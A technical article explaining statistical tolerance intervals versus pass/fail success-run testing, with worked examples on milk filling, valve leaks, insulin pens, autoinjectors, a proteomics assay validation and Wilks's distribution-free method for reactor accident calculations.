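# Tolerance intervals on measured data as an alternative to pass/fail testing

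## Counting passes and bounding a measurement

Claims about the safety or quality of a large number of items often take the form "at least 95% of them meet the limit". Nobody can test every item, so the claim must rest on a sample. An engineer can count how many sampled items pass, or measure each one and use the measurements to compute a boundary that most of the population should stay within. Statisticians call pass/fail results attributes data and measured values variables data. They call the boundary a tolerance limit, or a tolerance interval if it has two ends. Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, lists quality control, engineering design tests, environmental monitoring and bioequivalence testing among the uses of these intervals, and names papers by Wilks and Wald from 1941 to 1943 as some of the earliest work on them.

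Measuring can support the same claim as counting passes with far fewer units, about 20 instead of 59 in a common case. Unlike counting, it usually requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The merits of this tradeoff differ considerably among tests of fuel injectors, aircraft alloys and language models.

The specification limit is the fixed value that a unit has to stay above or below. The content, P, is the proportion of the population claimed to meet that limit, which device engineers call reliability. The confidence, C, is how often, over repeated samples, the procedure makes a true claim about the content. The shorthand 95/95 means 95% confidence that at least 95% of the population meets the limit, and 95/99 means the same confidence for at least 99%.

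### The success-run test

The simplest pass/fail test allows no failures. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997), a review published by the engineering society SAE, defines a success run as a series of n independent tests without failure. The required sample size can be found with a one-line probability calculation.

Suppose that exactly a proportion P of the population meets the limit. A unit drawn at random passes with probability P, and n independent units all pass with probability Pⁿ. If the true content is lower than P, a clean run is rarer still. The tester therefore chooses n large enough that

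Pⁿ ≤ 1 − C

and claims a content of at least P only after a clean run. A population that falls short of P then earns the claim by luck in at most a fraction 1 − C of tests. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln P. Jose (2023), a columnist for the trade magazine *Quality Digest*, describes this formula as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes with attributes data.

For 95/95 the formula gives 58.4, so the test needs 59 units. With 58 units, a population of exactly 95% content would pass with probability 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051, slightly more than the 5% allowed, and one more unit lowers that to 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048. For 95/99 the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 units. A content of 99.9% would need 2,995. At 95% confidence, testing n units without a failure rules out failure rates above roughly 3/n, so each tenfold cut in the tolerable failure rate requires about ten times as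 many units.

An example from electronics shows how slowly demonstrated reliability rises as more units pass. Electronics Cooling's *Statistics Corner A Failure to Fail* (2025) describes 25 samples of one combination of chip package and solder that went through 3,600 thermal cycles without growing tin whiskers, the fine metal filaments that can short a circuit. It gives their reliability as 92% with 90% confidence. Other combinations had 150 samples, six times as many, which raised the figure only to 98%. The plain formula gives 91.2% for 25 units. A Bayesian version, which assumes at the start that every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, replaces n by n + 1 and gives 91.5%, which would account for the published figure. The same substitution reduces a required sample of 59 units to 58, so the choice of formula makes little difference.

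The confidence in these statements is a property of the test, not the probability that a particular population which passed is good enough. If every lot from a supplier had a content of 94%, about 2.6% of the lots would pass a 59-unit test, and every pass would support a false claim. The test limits how often bad lots pass, but the proportion of passing lots that are bad also depends on the quality of the lots the supplier sends.

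The test also often fails good populations. A population with a true content of 99%, well above the 95% being tested, has only a 55% chance of producing 59 units without a failure. That chance rises to 94% only when the true content is 99.9%.

### What the count leaves out

A pass/fail record shows which side of the limit each unit fell on, but not how far from the limit it was. An example with twenty cartons of milk shows the effect of losing this information.

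Young uses a textbook data set from a machine that fills containers with a litre of milk. At the end of a shift, staff measured 20 containers. The amounts ran from 0.968 to 1.046 litres, with a mean of 1.0036 and a sample standard deviation of 0.0221. Suppose the specification required at least 0.95 litres. All 20 containers would pass, but the count alone would show, at 95% confidence, only that at least 86% of the machine's containers meet that limit, since 0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

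The measurements support a stronger claim than the count of passes does. The mean lies 2.43 standard deviations above the supposed limit of 0.95 litres, and according to Young's table, a 95/95 claim from 20 units needs at least 2.396. This minimum is the k-factor, the number of sample standard deviations between the sample mean and a tolerance limit. Software calculates it from a distribution related to Student's t. Here it gives a lower tolerance limit of 0.9506 litres, just above 0.95, so the 20 containers support a 95/95 claim that would need 59 containers in a success-run test.

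If we raise the supposed limit to 0.96 litres, every container still passes and the count still supports 86%, but the measured sample no longer supports 95/95. Young's lower limit for a content of 90% is 0.961 litres, so the sample still narrowly supports 95/90. The count is the same at both supposed limits because it leaves out how far each container is from the limit.

The saving comes from assuming that the volumes are normally distributed. None of the 20 containers held less than 0.968 litres, so the sample has no observations near 0.95. The statement about that region comes from a normal curve fitted to the data, which is why statisticians call such a limit normal-theory. Young ran a standard test of normality on the milk data and found no sign of a departure from it (p = 0.62), though with 20 values such a test can easily miss one far out in the tail. Distribution-free limits avoid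 the assumption but need larger samples.

### Three limits from one sample

People often confuse tolerance intervals with confidence and prediction intervals, and the differences are large enough to reverse a decision. Luko and Brown, in an article for the standards organisation ASTM, name these three as the common types and say that the choice depends on the purpose. They also say that the topic is not generally well understood.

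An engineer measures the leak rates of 30 valves. The rates follow a normal distribution, with a sample mean of 10.0 millilitres per hour and a sample standard deviation of 1.0. High leak rates are bad, so the engineer wants an upper limit. Each of the three limits is a 95% limit and lies some number of standard deviations above the sample mean.

| Upper limit | Standard deviations above the mean | Value (ml/h) | What it bounds |
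|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence bound on the mean | 0.31 | 10.31 | the average leak rate of all valves |
| 95% prediction limit | 1.73 | 11.73 | the leak rate of one further valve |
| 95/95 tolerance limit | 2.22 | 12.22 | the leak rates of at least 95% of all valves |

The upper bound on the mean is the sample mean plus 0.31 sample standard deviations, where 0.31 is 1.699, the relevant value of Student's t-distribution, divided by the square root of 30. It applies only to the average, not to individual valves. In a normal population, about 38% of the valves would leak more than the bound of 10.31. With more data, the bound approaches the population mean, however widely the valves vary.

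The prediction limit multiplies the same 1.699 by √(1 + 1/30), which allows for the scatter of one new valve as well as the uncertainty about the mean. It suits a buyer receiving a single valve, while the tolerance limit suits a manufacturer who will ship thousands and wants a limit that covers nearly all of them. If the specification limit were 12.0, the prediction limit would fall inside it and the tolerance limit would not.

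The formal definition of a tolerance limit contains two probabilities, one nested in the other. For a limit computed from a sample, some fixed but unknown fraction of the population lies on the intended side. Another sample would give another limit and another fraction. Young defines a tolerance limit as one for which this fraction is at least P in a proportion C of samples. For 95/95, the procedure yields a limit that covers at least 95% of the population in 95 samples out of 100, and less in the other five. The statistical appendix *Generic Definition of Statistical Intervals and Formulas for Computing Coverage Probabilities* defines the coverage probability of all such intervals as the chance that the interval a procedure produces contains what its user claims it contains.

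A prediction limit has only one probability, which averages over chance variation in both the sample and the next valve. Francq, Berger and Boachie (2020) explain in *To tolerate or to agree*, a tutorial for people who compare measuring instruments, that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of the population on average but is too narrow to cover 95% in nearly half of cases.

If the population mean is zero and the standard deviation is one, the true 95th percentile is 1.645. Over repeated samples of 30 valves, the prediction limit averages about 1.71. It varies with a standard deviation of about 0.29 because the sample mean and the sample standard deviation both vary. In about 41% of samples, it falls below 1.645 and so covers less than 95% of the population. In the worst tenth of samples, it covers less than about 91%. The tolerance limit averages about 2.20, which is about half a population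 standard deviation higher, so it falls below 1.645 in only 5% of samples.

With more data, the prediction limit falls short by much less, but not less often. With 300 valves it falls short in about 47% of samples, and this frequency approaches one half as the sample grows. Prediction and tolerance limits both converge on the true percentile, with the tolerance limit approaching from the safe side. Someone applying a limit to a single new unit may reasonably accept a guarantee that holds on average over possible samples. That guarantee offers little protection to a factory that applies one limit to ten thousand units, because all of them depend on the one sample it drew.

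To see whether two clinical instruments agree, researchers often take the mean difference between them plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, a method that Bland and Altman popularised in 1986. This interval treats the sample mean and standard deviation as if they were the population's. Francq and colleagues simulated a million samples at each of a range of sizes and found that the interval's average coverage was always below 95% and fell sharply in small samples. The prediction interval averaged exactly 95% at every size.

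A one-sided tolerance limit can also be described as a confidence bound on a percentile, which is often easier to use. An upper limit covers at least 95% of the population exactly when it is at or above the 95th percentile. A 95/95 upper tolerance limit is therefore a 95% upper confidence bound on the 95th percentile. The engineer with the valves can say, with 95% confidence, that the 95th percentile of the leak rate is no higher than 12.22.

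Francq and colleagues point out that the equivalence does not hold for two-sided intervals. An interval that leaves 1% of the population beyond one end and 4% beyond the other still covers 95%, but the end with 4% beyond it falls short of the percentile that cuts off 2.5%. An engineer who cares about each tail separately needs a stricter construction, which gives a wider interval. For the milk containers at 90% content and 95% confidence, Young gets 0.952 to 1.055 litres for the ordinary two-sided interval and 0.947 to 1.060 for the one that controls both tails.

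### A validation that computed two kinds of interval

The names cause some of the confusion. The prediction interval is also called a "β-expectation tolerance interval", where β is the proportion it covers on average. The interval with a separate confidence level is called a "content" tolerance interval. Both can appear in the same report as "95% tolerance intervals", so readers have to check the decision rule to see what a pass means.

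Khalil, Dierick and colleagues (2026) computed both in *Prospective ICH Q2(R2)-Aligned Total-Error Validation of Label-Free Untargeted Proteomics*. Antibody drugs are made in living cells, and traces of the cells' own proteins, called host-cell proteins, stay in the product, where some can provoke immune reactions. The researchers, all at the drug company GSK, wanted to show that a mass-spectrometry method measures the total of these proteins well enough for quality control. They followed *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures*, an international guideline on validating laboratory methods that the European Medicines Agency publishes and that took effect in June 2024.

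They added known amounts of labelled protein to a reference antibody, at seven levels from 20 to 80 nanograms, and measured them in four independent assay runs. The mean of three injections counted as one result. Five levels were measured in all four runs, giving 12 results each. The other two, 40 and 60 nanograms, were measured in only one run, giving three results each. The results were low throughout, averaging 15% to 19% below the amount added, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 percentage points.

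At each level, Khalil and colleagues computed a 95% β-expectation interval and a 95/95 content interval for the error of future results. Their rule used only the β-expectation interval, which had to lie wholly within the acceptance limits of ±30% error for a level to pass. All seven levels passed. The 60-nanogram level came closest to failing, with an interval from −26.6% to −10.0%.

A pass under this rule means that the next result at that level, a mean of three injections, should fall within 30% of the true amount with a probability of at least 95%. This probability is an average over random variation in the validation experiment. The rule attaches no confidence level to the share of all future results that will fall within that range. That may be a sensible standard for one laboratory and one antibody, but it is a weaker claim than 95/95.

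The paper also reports that the 95/95 intervals lay within ±30% at every level, which would justify the stronger claim. There is reason to be careful with this result, because a content interval has to meet an extra requirement and so should be wider than the β-expectation interval from the same data. In this study it is narrower at six of the seven levels; at 60 nanograms it spans 10.7 percentage points against 16.6. For the β-expectation interval, the researchers used Student's t-distribution, which gives much wider intervals when samples are small. For the content interval, they used a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data, and four runs leave little to resample. According to their methods section, they also took the half-width from the 95th percentile of the signed error. If the software does the same, 5% of simulated errors lie beyond each end and only 90% lie inside.

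The approximate formula for content intervals in Francq and colleagues' tutorial gives a rough check when applied to the study's own standard deviations and degrees of freedom. The intervals at the five levels with 12 results stay within the limits, and the nearest reaches about −29%. At 40 and 60 nanograms, the lower end is roughly −35%, which is outside the limits. The check is probably too harsh on those two levels, because Khalil and colleagues smoothed their standard deviations across all seven levels and so used more information than three results provide. They had also included 40 and 60 nanograms only for a preliminary look at linearity. Still, a laboratory that validates a method once and then reports results for years would want the 95/95 claim, which on these data looks sound at five levels and unproven at the other two.

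## Injector doses: computing normal-theory limits

Makers of injection devices need the stronger kind of claim, with content and confidence stated separately. A patient who sets an insulin pen to 40 units needs to receive close to 40 units, whichever pen the pharmacy supplies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a test for this in ISO 11608-1, which covers pen injectors and autoinjectors (typically spring-driven devices that deliver a single dose). The standard's third edition, *Needle-based injection systems for medical use* (2014), sets out the calculation.

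The tester expels a dose, weighs it and converts the weight to a volume using the density of the liquid. For a pen with an adjustable dose, the tester does this at the smallest, middle and largest settings. The n measurements at one setting have a sample mean x̄ and a sample standard deviation s. If L and U are the lower and upper specification limits, the actual k is

k_act = the smaller of (U − x̄)/s and (x̄ − L)/s

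The actual k is the distance from the sample mean to the nearer specification limit, in sample standard deviations. The tester compares it with a target k from a table, which lists values by sample size n and by the proportion of doses the interval must contain with 95% confidence. If the actual k is at least the target, the tolerance interval from x̄ − ks to x̄ + ks, calculated with the target k, fits between the specification limits, and the device passes at that dose setting.

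The limits are absolute for small doses and relative for large ones. An insulin pen may be off by up to one unit (0.01 ml) for doses up to 20 units, and by up to 5% for larger doses. The two limits are equal at 20 units.

### Sixty insulin pens

The manufacturer NEST Scientific lists requirements of 60 measurements, 97.5% content and a two-sided k of 2.670 for testing pens in cool, standard and warm air. Its table is not fully reliable, because it also gives two different k-factors for 20 measurements at 97.5% content. A published test of two insulin pens is a better source.

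Abdel-Tawab and three co-authors (2015) tested 60 SoloSTAR pens and 60 FlexTouch pens under the 2012 edition of the standard. Sanofi, which makes SoloSTAR, sponsored the study and employed two of the co-authors. One investigator took one dose each of 1, 40 and 80 units from every pen, using the front, middle and rear thirds of the cartridge, and weighed each dose. The paper reports 60 measurements and a content of 97.5% for each tolerance interval. It does not give the k-factor, but dividing half the width of each 80-unit interval by the standard deviation gives about 2.67.

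| Pen | Dose set (units) | Mean | Standard deviation | 95/97.5 tolerance interval | Specification limits | Actual k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoloSTAR | 1 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.77 to 1.28 | 0 to 2 | about 10 |
| FlexTouch | 1 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.90 to 1.17 | 0 to 2 | about 19 |
| SoloSTAR | 40 | 39.88 | 0.50 | 38.53 to 41.22 | 38 to 42 | 3.7 |
| FlexTouch | 40 | 39.66 | 0.36 | 38.69 to 40.63 | 38 to 42 | 4.6 |
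| SoloSTAR | 80 | 79.64 | 0.60 | 78.04 to 81.24 | 76 to 84 | 6.1 |
| FlexTouch | 80 | 79.33 | 0.70 | 77.46 to 81.19 | 76 to 84 | 4.8 |

Both pens passed at every setting. A success-run test would need 119 doses without a failure to show 97.5% content at 95% confidence, so measuring the doses roughly halves the sample here. The measurements also support a higher content than the standard requires. Even the lowest actual k in the table, 3.7, is enough to show about 99.8% content at the same confidence, for which a success-run test would need 1,497 doses. That larger claim depends on doses following the normal curve well beyond the range of the 60 measured at that setting.

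The 40-unit results also show that comparing averages can favour one product while comparing tolerance intervals favours another. Abdel-Tawab found SoloSTAR's average significantly closer to the target (p = 0.009). FlexTouch delivered slightly too little on average, but its doses varied less, which left more room between its tolerance interval and the specification limit.

### The one-sided factor

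The target k is easiest to derive when only one limit matters. Suppose high values are bad and the measurements follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A proportion P of the population then lies below μ + z_P σ, where z_P is the corresponding percentile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for P = 95%). An engineer who knew μ and σ could set k to 1.645.

The engineer has only the estimates x̄ and s, and must choose k so that the limit x̄ + ks reaches the true percentile in a proportion C of samples:

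Pr(x̄ + ks ≥ μ + z_P σ) = C

Subtracting x̄ from both sides of the inequality and multiplying by √n/σ gives

k√n · (s/σ) ≥ √n(μ − x̄)/σ + z_P √n

The term √n(μ − x̄)/σ is the error of the sample mean, scaled so that it follows a standard normal distribution. If we call it Z and divide by s/σ, the condition becomes

(Z + z_P √n) / (s/σ) ≤ k√n

The ratio on the left follows the noncentral t distribution. Student's t is a standard normal variable divided by an independent estimate of its standard deviation, so it is centred on zero. The noncentral version adds a constant, here z_P √n, to the numerator before the division. It has a long right tail because the ratio is large when a sample has a small s. Its shape depends only on that constant and on the n − 1 degrees of freedom in s.

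For the condition to hold in a proportion C of samples, k√n must equal the value that the ratio stays below with probability C. Hence

k = t(C; n − 1, z_P √n) / √n

The factor k does not depend on the unknown μ and σ, so the same factor applies to millilitres of milk and units of insulin. For a 95/95 limit with a sample of 20, the shift is 1.645 × √20 = 7.36. The 95th percentile of the noncentral t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom and that shift is about 10.7, and dividing by √20 gives k = 2.396, the factor used for the milk containers. By symmetry, a lower limit, x̄ − ks, uses the same k.

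| Units measured | One-sided k, 95/95 | Two-sided k, 95/95 (Howe's formula, below) | Content shown if all units pass, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 5.09 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.91 | 3.38 | 74% |
| 15 | 2.57 | 2.95 | 82% |
| 20 | 2.40 | 2.75 | 86% |
| 30 | 2.22 | 2.55 | 90% |
| 60 | 2.02 | 2.33 | 95% |

The one-sided factor falls towards 1.645 as the sample grows. It is large for small samples mainly because they often understate the standard deviation. With five units, one sample in 20 gives an s below 42% of the true value. With 20 units the figure is 73%, and with 60 it is 85%.

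A measured sample of five can therefore support a 95/95 claim, but only if its mean lies more than four standard deviations inside the limit. The table gives the margin required to pass, but the probability of passing depends on the product's true margin.

### The two-sided factor

With two limits, the proportion of the population between x̄ − ks and x̄ + ks depends on x̄ and s in a way that no longer reduces to a single ratio. An interval that would be wide enough if centred on the population mean can miss too much of the population if it sits too far to one side, though extra width can make up for this.

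For each possible error in the sample mean, the exact calculation finds how large ks must be for the interval to cover P, then the probability that ks is at least that large. It averages these probabilities over all possible errors and adjusts k until the average equals C. The integral has no closed form, so software evaluates it numerically. The one-sided factor also needs software or a table, but it is a percentile of a standard distribution.

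In 1969, the statistician W. G. Howe published an approximation that needs only common tables:

k ≈ z · √(1 + 1/n) · √((n − 1)/χ²)

Here z is the standard normal percentile at (1 + P)/2, which would be the right factor if μ and σ were known. The χ² term is the value that a chi-square variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below with probability 1 − C. The last square root allows for the chance that s underestimates σ.

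The middle term, √(1 + 1/n), allows for the interval being off center. If the sample mean misses μ by d population standard deviations, an interval around it must be longer by a factor of about 1 + d²/2 to cover the same proportion of the population. The average of d² over repeated samples is 1/n, so the average factor is about 1 + 1/(2n), which is nearly the same as √(1 + 1/n).

For the insulin pens, z is 2.241 at 97.5% content, the middle term is 1.008 and the last term is 1.180. Their product is 2.668, which agrees with NEST's figure of 2.670. For 20 measurements, where the entries of 2.760 and 2.670 are inconsistent, the formula gives 3.15 at the stated content of 97.5% and 2.75 at 95%, so 2.760 is probably the factor for 95% with the wrong content printed beside it. A manufacturer who copied either number for a 97.5% claim would use too low a target.

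Like the ordinary two-sided interval for the milk containers, this one controls only the total proportion inside it, not the proportion in each tail. The difference matters for insulin because too much and too little cause different harms. FlexTouch's doses at 80 units averaged below the target, so any doses outside the limits would mostly be too small.

An engineer who wants to control each tail must require both ends of the interval to lie beyond the matching population percentiles in the same sample. A simple, slightly conservative method is to compute two one-sided limits, each with half the permitted failures and half the permitted risk of error. For 60 pens, each limit then has a content of 98.75% and a confidence of 97.5%, which raises k from 2.67 to about 2.8, and every result in the pen study would still pass.

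ISO directs testers to the injector standard's annex or to ISO 16269-6 for the target factors. ISO 16269-6, *Statistical interpretation of data* (2013), covers one-sided and two-sided tolerance intervals. It gives one method for normal data and a distribution-free method for any continuous distribution. It also has a procedure for two-sided intervals when several normal samples share an unknown variance. The 2014 injector standard cites the 2014 edition of ISO 16269-6.

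The fourth edition of the injector standard, ISO's *Needle-based injection systems for medical use* (2022), keeps the tables in a mandatory annex and labels them for normally distributed data. It updated the recommended sample sizes and lets manufacturers justify others, so the 60 measurements of 2012 need not apply to every current test. It also discusses attributes data alongside variables data. The tests are meant to verify a design, and ISO does not intend their contents and confidence levels as criteria for releasing production lots.

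### Twenty autoinjectors at each fill volume

Drug companies often settle the dose late in development, when the autoinjector already exists. If the chosen dose is smaller than planned, putting less liquid in the same device would be convenient. But the plunger then sits lower in the syringe, so the driving rod travels further and hits the plunger harder. The impact could force out some of the drug before the needle reaches its intended depth.

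In *Assessment of Flexible Dosing Volumes in an Existing Spring-Driven Autoinjector Platform*, Derakhshandeh, Eshraghi and colleagues (2026), from Purdue University and Eli Lilly, tested whether the dose stays accurate when the fill volume varies. They used three models, designed for 0.5, 1 and 2 ml, and filled each to between half and all of its design volume. For each of 11 combinations of model and volume, they used 20 devices to inject through a membrane into a jar, and weighed the jar before and after.

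They rescaled the doses so that 0 is the lower specification limit and 1 the upper, and computed 95/99 tolerance intervals.

| Designed for (ml) | Filled with (ml) | 95/99 tolerance interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 to 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.45 |
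| 2 | 1.25 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.30 to 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.30 to 0.42 |

All 11 intervals lie well inside the limits. Derakhshandeh and colleagues conclude that, with 95% confidence, at least 99% of the devices deliver a dose within the specified range. They used 220 devices in all, whereas a success-run test would need 299 per combination, or 3,289 in all, to show the same.

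The paper does not state the k-factor, but Howe's formula gives 3.62 for 20 units at 95/99. With that factor, the widest interval, for 0.75 ml in the 1 ml device, implies a standard deviation of about 0.033. The mean in that case is 0.29, so the lower limit is about 8.7 standard deviations from it, well over the 3.62 required.

The researchers give little evidence of normality. They computed the intervals "knowing the attribute is normally distributed and independent", but they report no test of either property, and outsiders cannot check because the raw data are confidential. In their methods section, they also describe the statistical analysis as a comparison of fill volumes, not intended to give population-level confidence bounds on meeting the specification, yet their conclusion about 99% of devices is such a bound.

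The exact shape of the distribution matters less because the margin is large. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 98.7% of any population, normal or not, lies within 8.7 standard deviations of its mean. That is close to the 99% claim, and the other ten combinations have more margin. However, the inequality requires the true mean and standard deviation, and 20 devices give only estimates.

A rare fault is a more serious threat than a slightly skewed distribution. Suppose that 2% of devices jam and deliver nothing. A sample of 20 would contain no jammed device 67% of the time. The measured doses would then give a narrow interval far inside the limits, but the claim that 99% of devices meet those limits would be false. A success-run test of 299 devices would miss the fault only about 0.2% of the time. The interval misses it because the sample shows only how working devices vary, and the normal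 assumption applies that variation to devices that fail for a different reason.

The sample also has to resemble the devices that patients will receive. Lilly made the parts on qualified production lines, but the researchers filled the syringes by pipette, assembled the final devices by hand and used water for the dose tests. The intervals therefore reflect the variation of laboratory filling rather than that of a commercial filling line.

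The study's evidence on broken syringes relies even more heavily on a fitted curve. Thirty devices at each combination of model and volume survived firing without visible cracks, which shows with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such devices would. The researchers also dropped a weight on 20 bare syringes from increasing heights until each broke, and fitted a lognormal distribution to the energies. They estimated a probability of failure below one in ten million for the largest model. A success-run test would need about 30 million syringes to show that at 95% confidence. The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because 20 breakages show only where syringes typically fail.

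### A printed autoinjector

Tests of a cheaper device illustrate the problems a small sample can cause. In *Open-source 3-D printable autoinjector*, Selvaraj, Kulkarni and Pearce (2023) designed an autoinjector whose materials cost less than seven Canadian dollars and tested it with insulin syringes filled with alcohol. They weighed each syringe and device empty, full and after injection to find the percentage of the liquid delivered. They made 30 measurements: 15 with 1 ml syringes, 10 with 0.5 ml and 5 with 0.3 ml.

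They assumed a normal distribution and required results to fall within 95% confidence intervals as their acceptance criterion. For the 1 ml syringes, they reported an interval from 98.28% to 99.58% and concluded that the delivered percentage would fall inside it 95% of the time. They treated a confidence interval for the mean as if it covered individual doses. The interval contains only seven of the 15 measured values, with an eighth on its lower boundary.

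The reported confidence interval for the mean of the 0.5 ml syringes is 99.51% to 99.54%, which contains none of the ten measurements, nor their mean of 97.6%. A confidence interval for a mean is centred on the sample mean, so there must be an error in calculation or reporting. Also, a criterion computed from the same results it is used to judge is no substitute for a specification limit fixed in advance.

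Selvaraj and colleagues published every weight, so readers can compute tolerance limits themselves. The concern is that an injector will deliver too little, which calls for a one-sided lower limit.

| Syringe | Measurements | Mean delivered | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Lowest value | Lower 95/95 tolerance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ml | 15 | 98.0% | 3.6 | 85.5% | 88.7% |
| 0.5 ml | 10 | 97.6% | 1.8 | 94.4% | 92.2% |
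| 0.3 ml | 5 | 90.9% | 6.1 | 83.9% | 65.0% |

The five small syringes show how much a k-factor of 4.20 lowers the tolerance limit. All five delivered at least 83% of the dose, but the data cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that more than 5% of such injections would deliver less than two-thirds of it. The researchers judged the design unsuitable for that size because the spring broke the syringe's plunger in some tests.

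The lower tolerance limit for the 1 ml syringes depends mainly on one injection, which delivered 85.5%. Leaving it out raises the limit from 88.7% to 96.0%, and the published confidence interval can be reproduced only without it. Leaving it out would be right if the low value was a weighing mistake, but if the device sometimes fails to empty a syringe, that injection is the most important result in the set.

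Neither limit is very reliable, because the data do not look like 15 draws from one normal population. The low value lies 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, even though including it increases the standard deviation. The 15 results also combine three needle lengths. The five results with the longest needle have a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the five with the middle length. The ISO procedure for several samples may not apply either, since it requires a common variance.

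Another problem with the ten 0.5 ml results is that a normal curve with their mean and standard deviation has almost 10% of its area above 100%, although a syringe cannot deliver more than its full contents. Taking more measurements would not fix this. An engineer could instead analyse the volume left in the syringe, using a distribution that starts at zero.

### Errors in the measurement itself

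The standard deviation in all these calculations includes the variation of the measuring apparatus as well as that of the devices. If the two are independent, their variances add:

σ²(observed) = σ²(devices) + σ²(measurement)

Random measurement error widens a tolerance interval and lowers the actual k, which makes it harder for a good device to pass but does not make a bad one look consistent. Systematic error is more dangerous because it could hide doses that are too small. A balance that reads half a unit high would raise every result by that amount without changing s, and more measurements on the same balance would not reveal the error.

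Engineers assess random error with a gauge repeatability and reproducibility (gauge R&R) study. Repeatability is the variation when the same person measures the same thing repeatedly with the same equipment, and reproducibility is the variation between people or set-ups. ISO limits the combined result to 20% of the specification range (the distance between the specification limits), or 30% for destructive tests. The gauge R&R figure should span at least two standard deviations either side of the mean. At that minimum span, the standard deviation of the measurement may be at most 5% of the specification range, or 7.5% for destructive tests.

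In ISO's example, the limits are ±0.01 ml, a range of 0.02 ml. A gauge R&R of 20% is therefore 0.004 ml, which corresponds to a measurement standard deviation of 0.001 ml. An insulin pen set to one unit has the same limits, and 0.001 ml is a tenth of a unit. The SoloSTAR pens' standard deviation at that setting was also a tenth of a unit, so apparatus with the largest permitted measurement error could have accounted for all of it. The pens would still have passed easily, because the limits are wide compared with the dose.

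Measurement error reduces the allowable variation between devices more when the claim is more demanding. Suppose the doses are centred between the limits. With 60 measurements and a target k of 2.67, the observed standard deviation can be at most 18.7% of the specification range. The devices' own standard deviation can then be at most 18.1% of the range if the measurement standard deviation is 5%, and 17.2% if it is 7.5%, the limit for destructive tests. For a 95/99 claim from 20 devices, the observed standard deviation can be at most 13.8% of the range. A measurement standard deviation of 7.5% lowers the maximum for the devices to 11.6%, about 16% less than with perfect measurement.

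The autoinjector study was far from this difficulty. Its largest observed standard deviation was about 3.3% of the specification range, with measurement error included.

The 20% and 30% limits appear again in a draft amendment, ISO's *Needle-based injection systems for medical use* (2025). According to its foreword, the changes neither add nor alter requirements. The final amendment, ISO's *Needle-based injection systems for medical use* (2026), published in April 2026, has the same percentages. Both versions explain how to apply these percentages to a function with only one specification limit, such as a maximum injection time, which has no range from which to take 20%. The tester sets a second endpoint, used only to judge the apparatus, either at a physical boundary such as zero seconds or at six standard deviations from the mean.

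The six-standard-deviation option can be lenient. Suppose 20 devices only just pass a one-sided 95/95 test, with their mean 2.4 standard deviations from the limit. The constructed range is then 8.4 standard deviations long, and 5% of that is 0.42 standard deviations. The apparatus could therefore account for about 18% (0.42²) of the observed variance and still meet the 20% rule. With a larger margin the range is longer, so an even less precise instrument would meet the rule.

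## Reactor accident calculations: limits without a distribution

The k-factors for injectors are valid only if the doses follow a normal distribution. Engineers who analyse reactor accidents want the same kind of 95/95 limit but rarely have grounds for assuming a particular distribution. In 1941 the American statistician Samuel Wilks published a method that works for any continuous distribution, and many of these engineers use it.

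In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, the reactor loses cooling water, and the fuel heats up. The metal tubes that hold the fuel, called cladding, can turn brittle and fail if they get too hot. In the United States, the peak cladding temperature has to stay below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Engineers can't test this on working power plants, so they calculate the temperature with a computer code that simulates the flow of water, steam and heat.

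Engineers long made these calculations with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, point out that in a nonlinear system it is often impossible to foresee which assumption is pessimistic. Two approximations that are each on the safe side may not be on the safe side when combined. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to allow "best-estimate" methods, which simulate the accident realistically and account for the uncertainty separately. Pun-Quach, in *A Statistical Framework for Distinguishing Between Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, notes that plant operators then also had to do more to justify their uncertainty estimates.

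The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as a pressure or a heat transfer coefficient. Each run of the code uses one random draw of all the inputs and produces one peak temperature. The population is all the peak temperatures that the code would produce from those input distributions, so the choice of distributions determines what the claim is about. *Non-parametric Order Statistics* (Shockling, 2015), a paper from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, gives the example of a claim about accidents in January, which should use the containment temperatures possible in January.

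The runs are slow, so analysts want as few as possible. They can fit a simpler model to the code's results, but this takes more runs as the number of uncertain inputs grows. Wilks's method takes the same number of runs regardless of how many inputs are uncertain.

### The largest of 59 runs

Let q be the true 95th percentile of the code's temperatures. By definition, a random run falls below q with probability 0.95, and n independent runs all fall below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. In every other case at least one run reaches q, and so does the largest. The largest of n values is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with probability

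C = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. With 59 runs the confidence is 95.2%, so the largest temperature is a 95/95 upper tolerance limit. Pál and Makai print 58 in their tables because they round 58.4 to the nearest whole number, but they add that engineers use 59.

A success-run test also needs 59 samples. The largest of 59 temperatures is below 2,200 °F exactly when all 59 are, so comparing the largest value with the limit always leads to the same decision as counting passes. A distribution-free limit therefore saves no samples over pass/fail testing. In the milk example, 20 containers were enough instead of 59 only because the calculation assumed a normal distribution.

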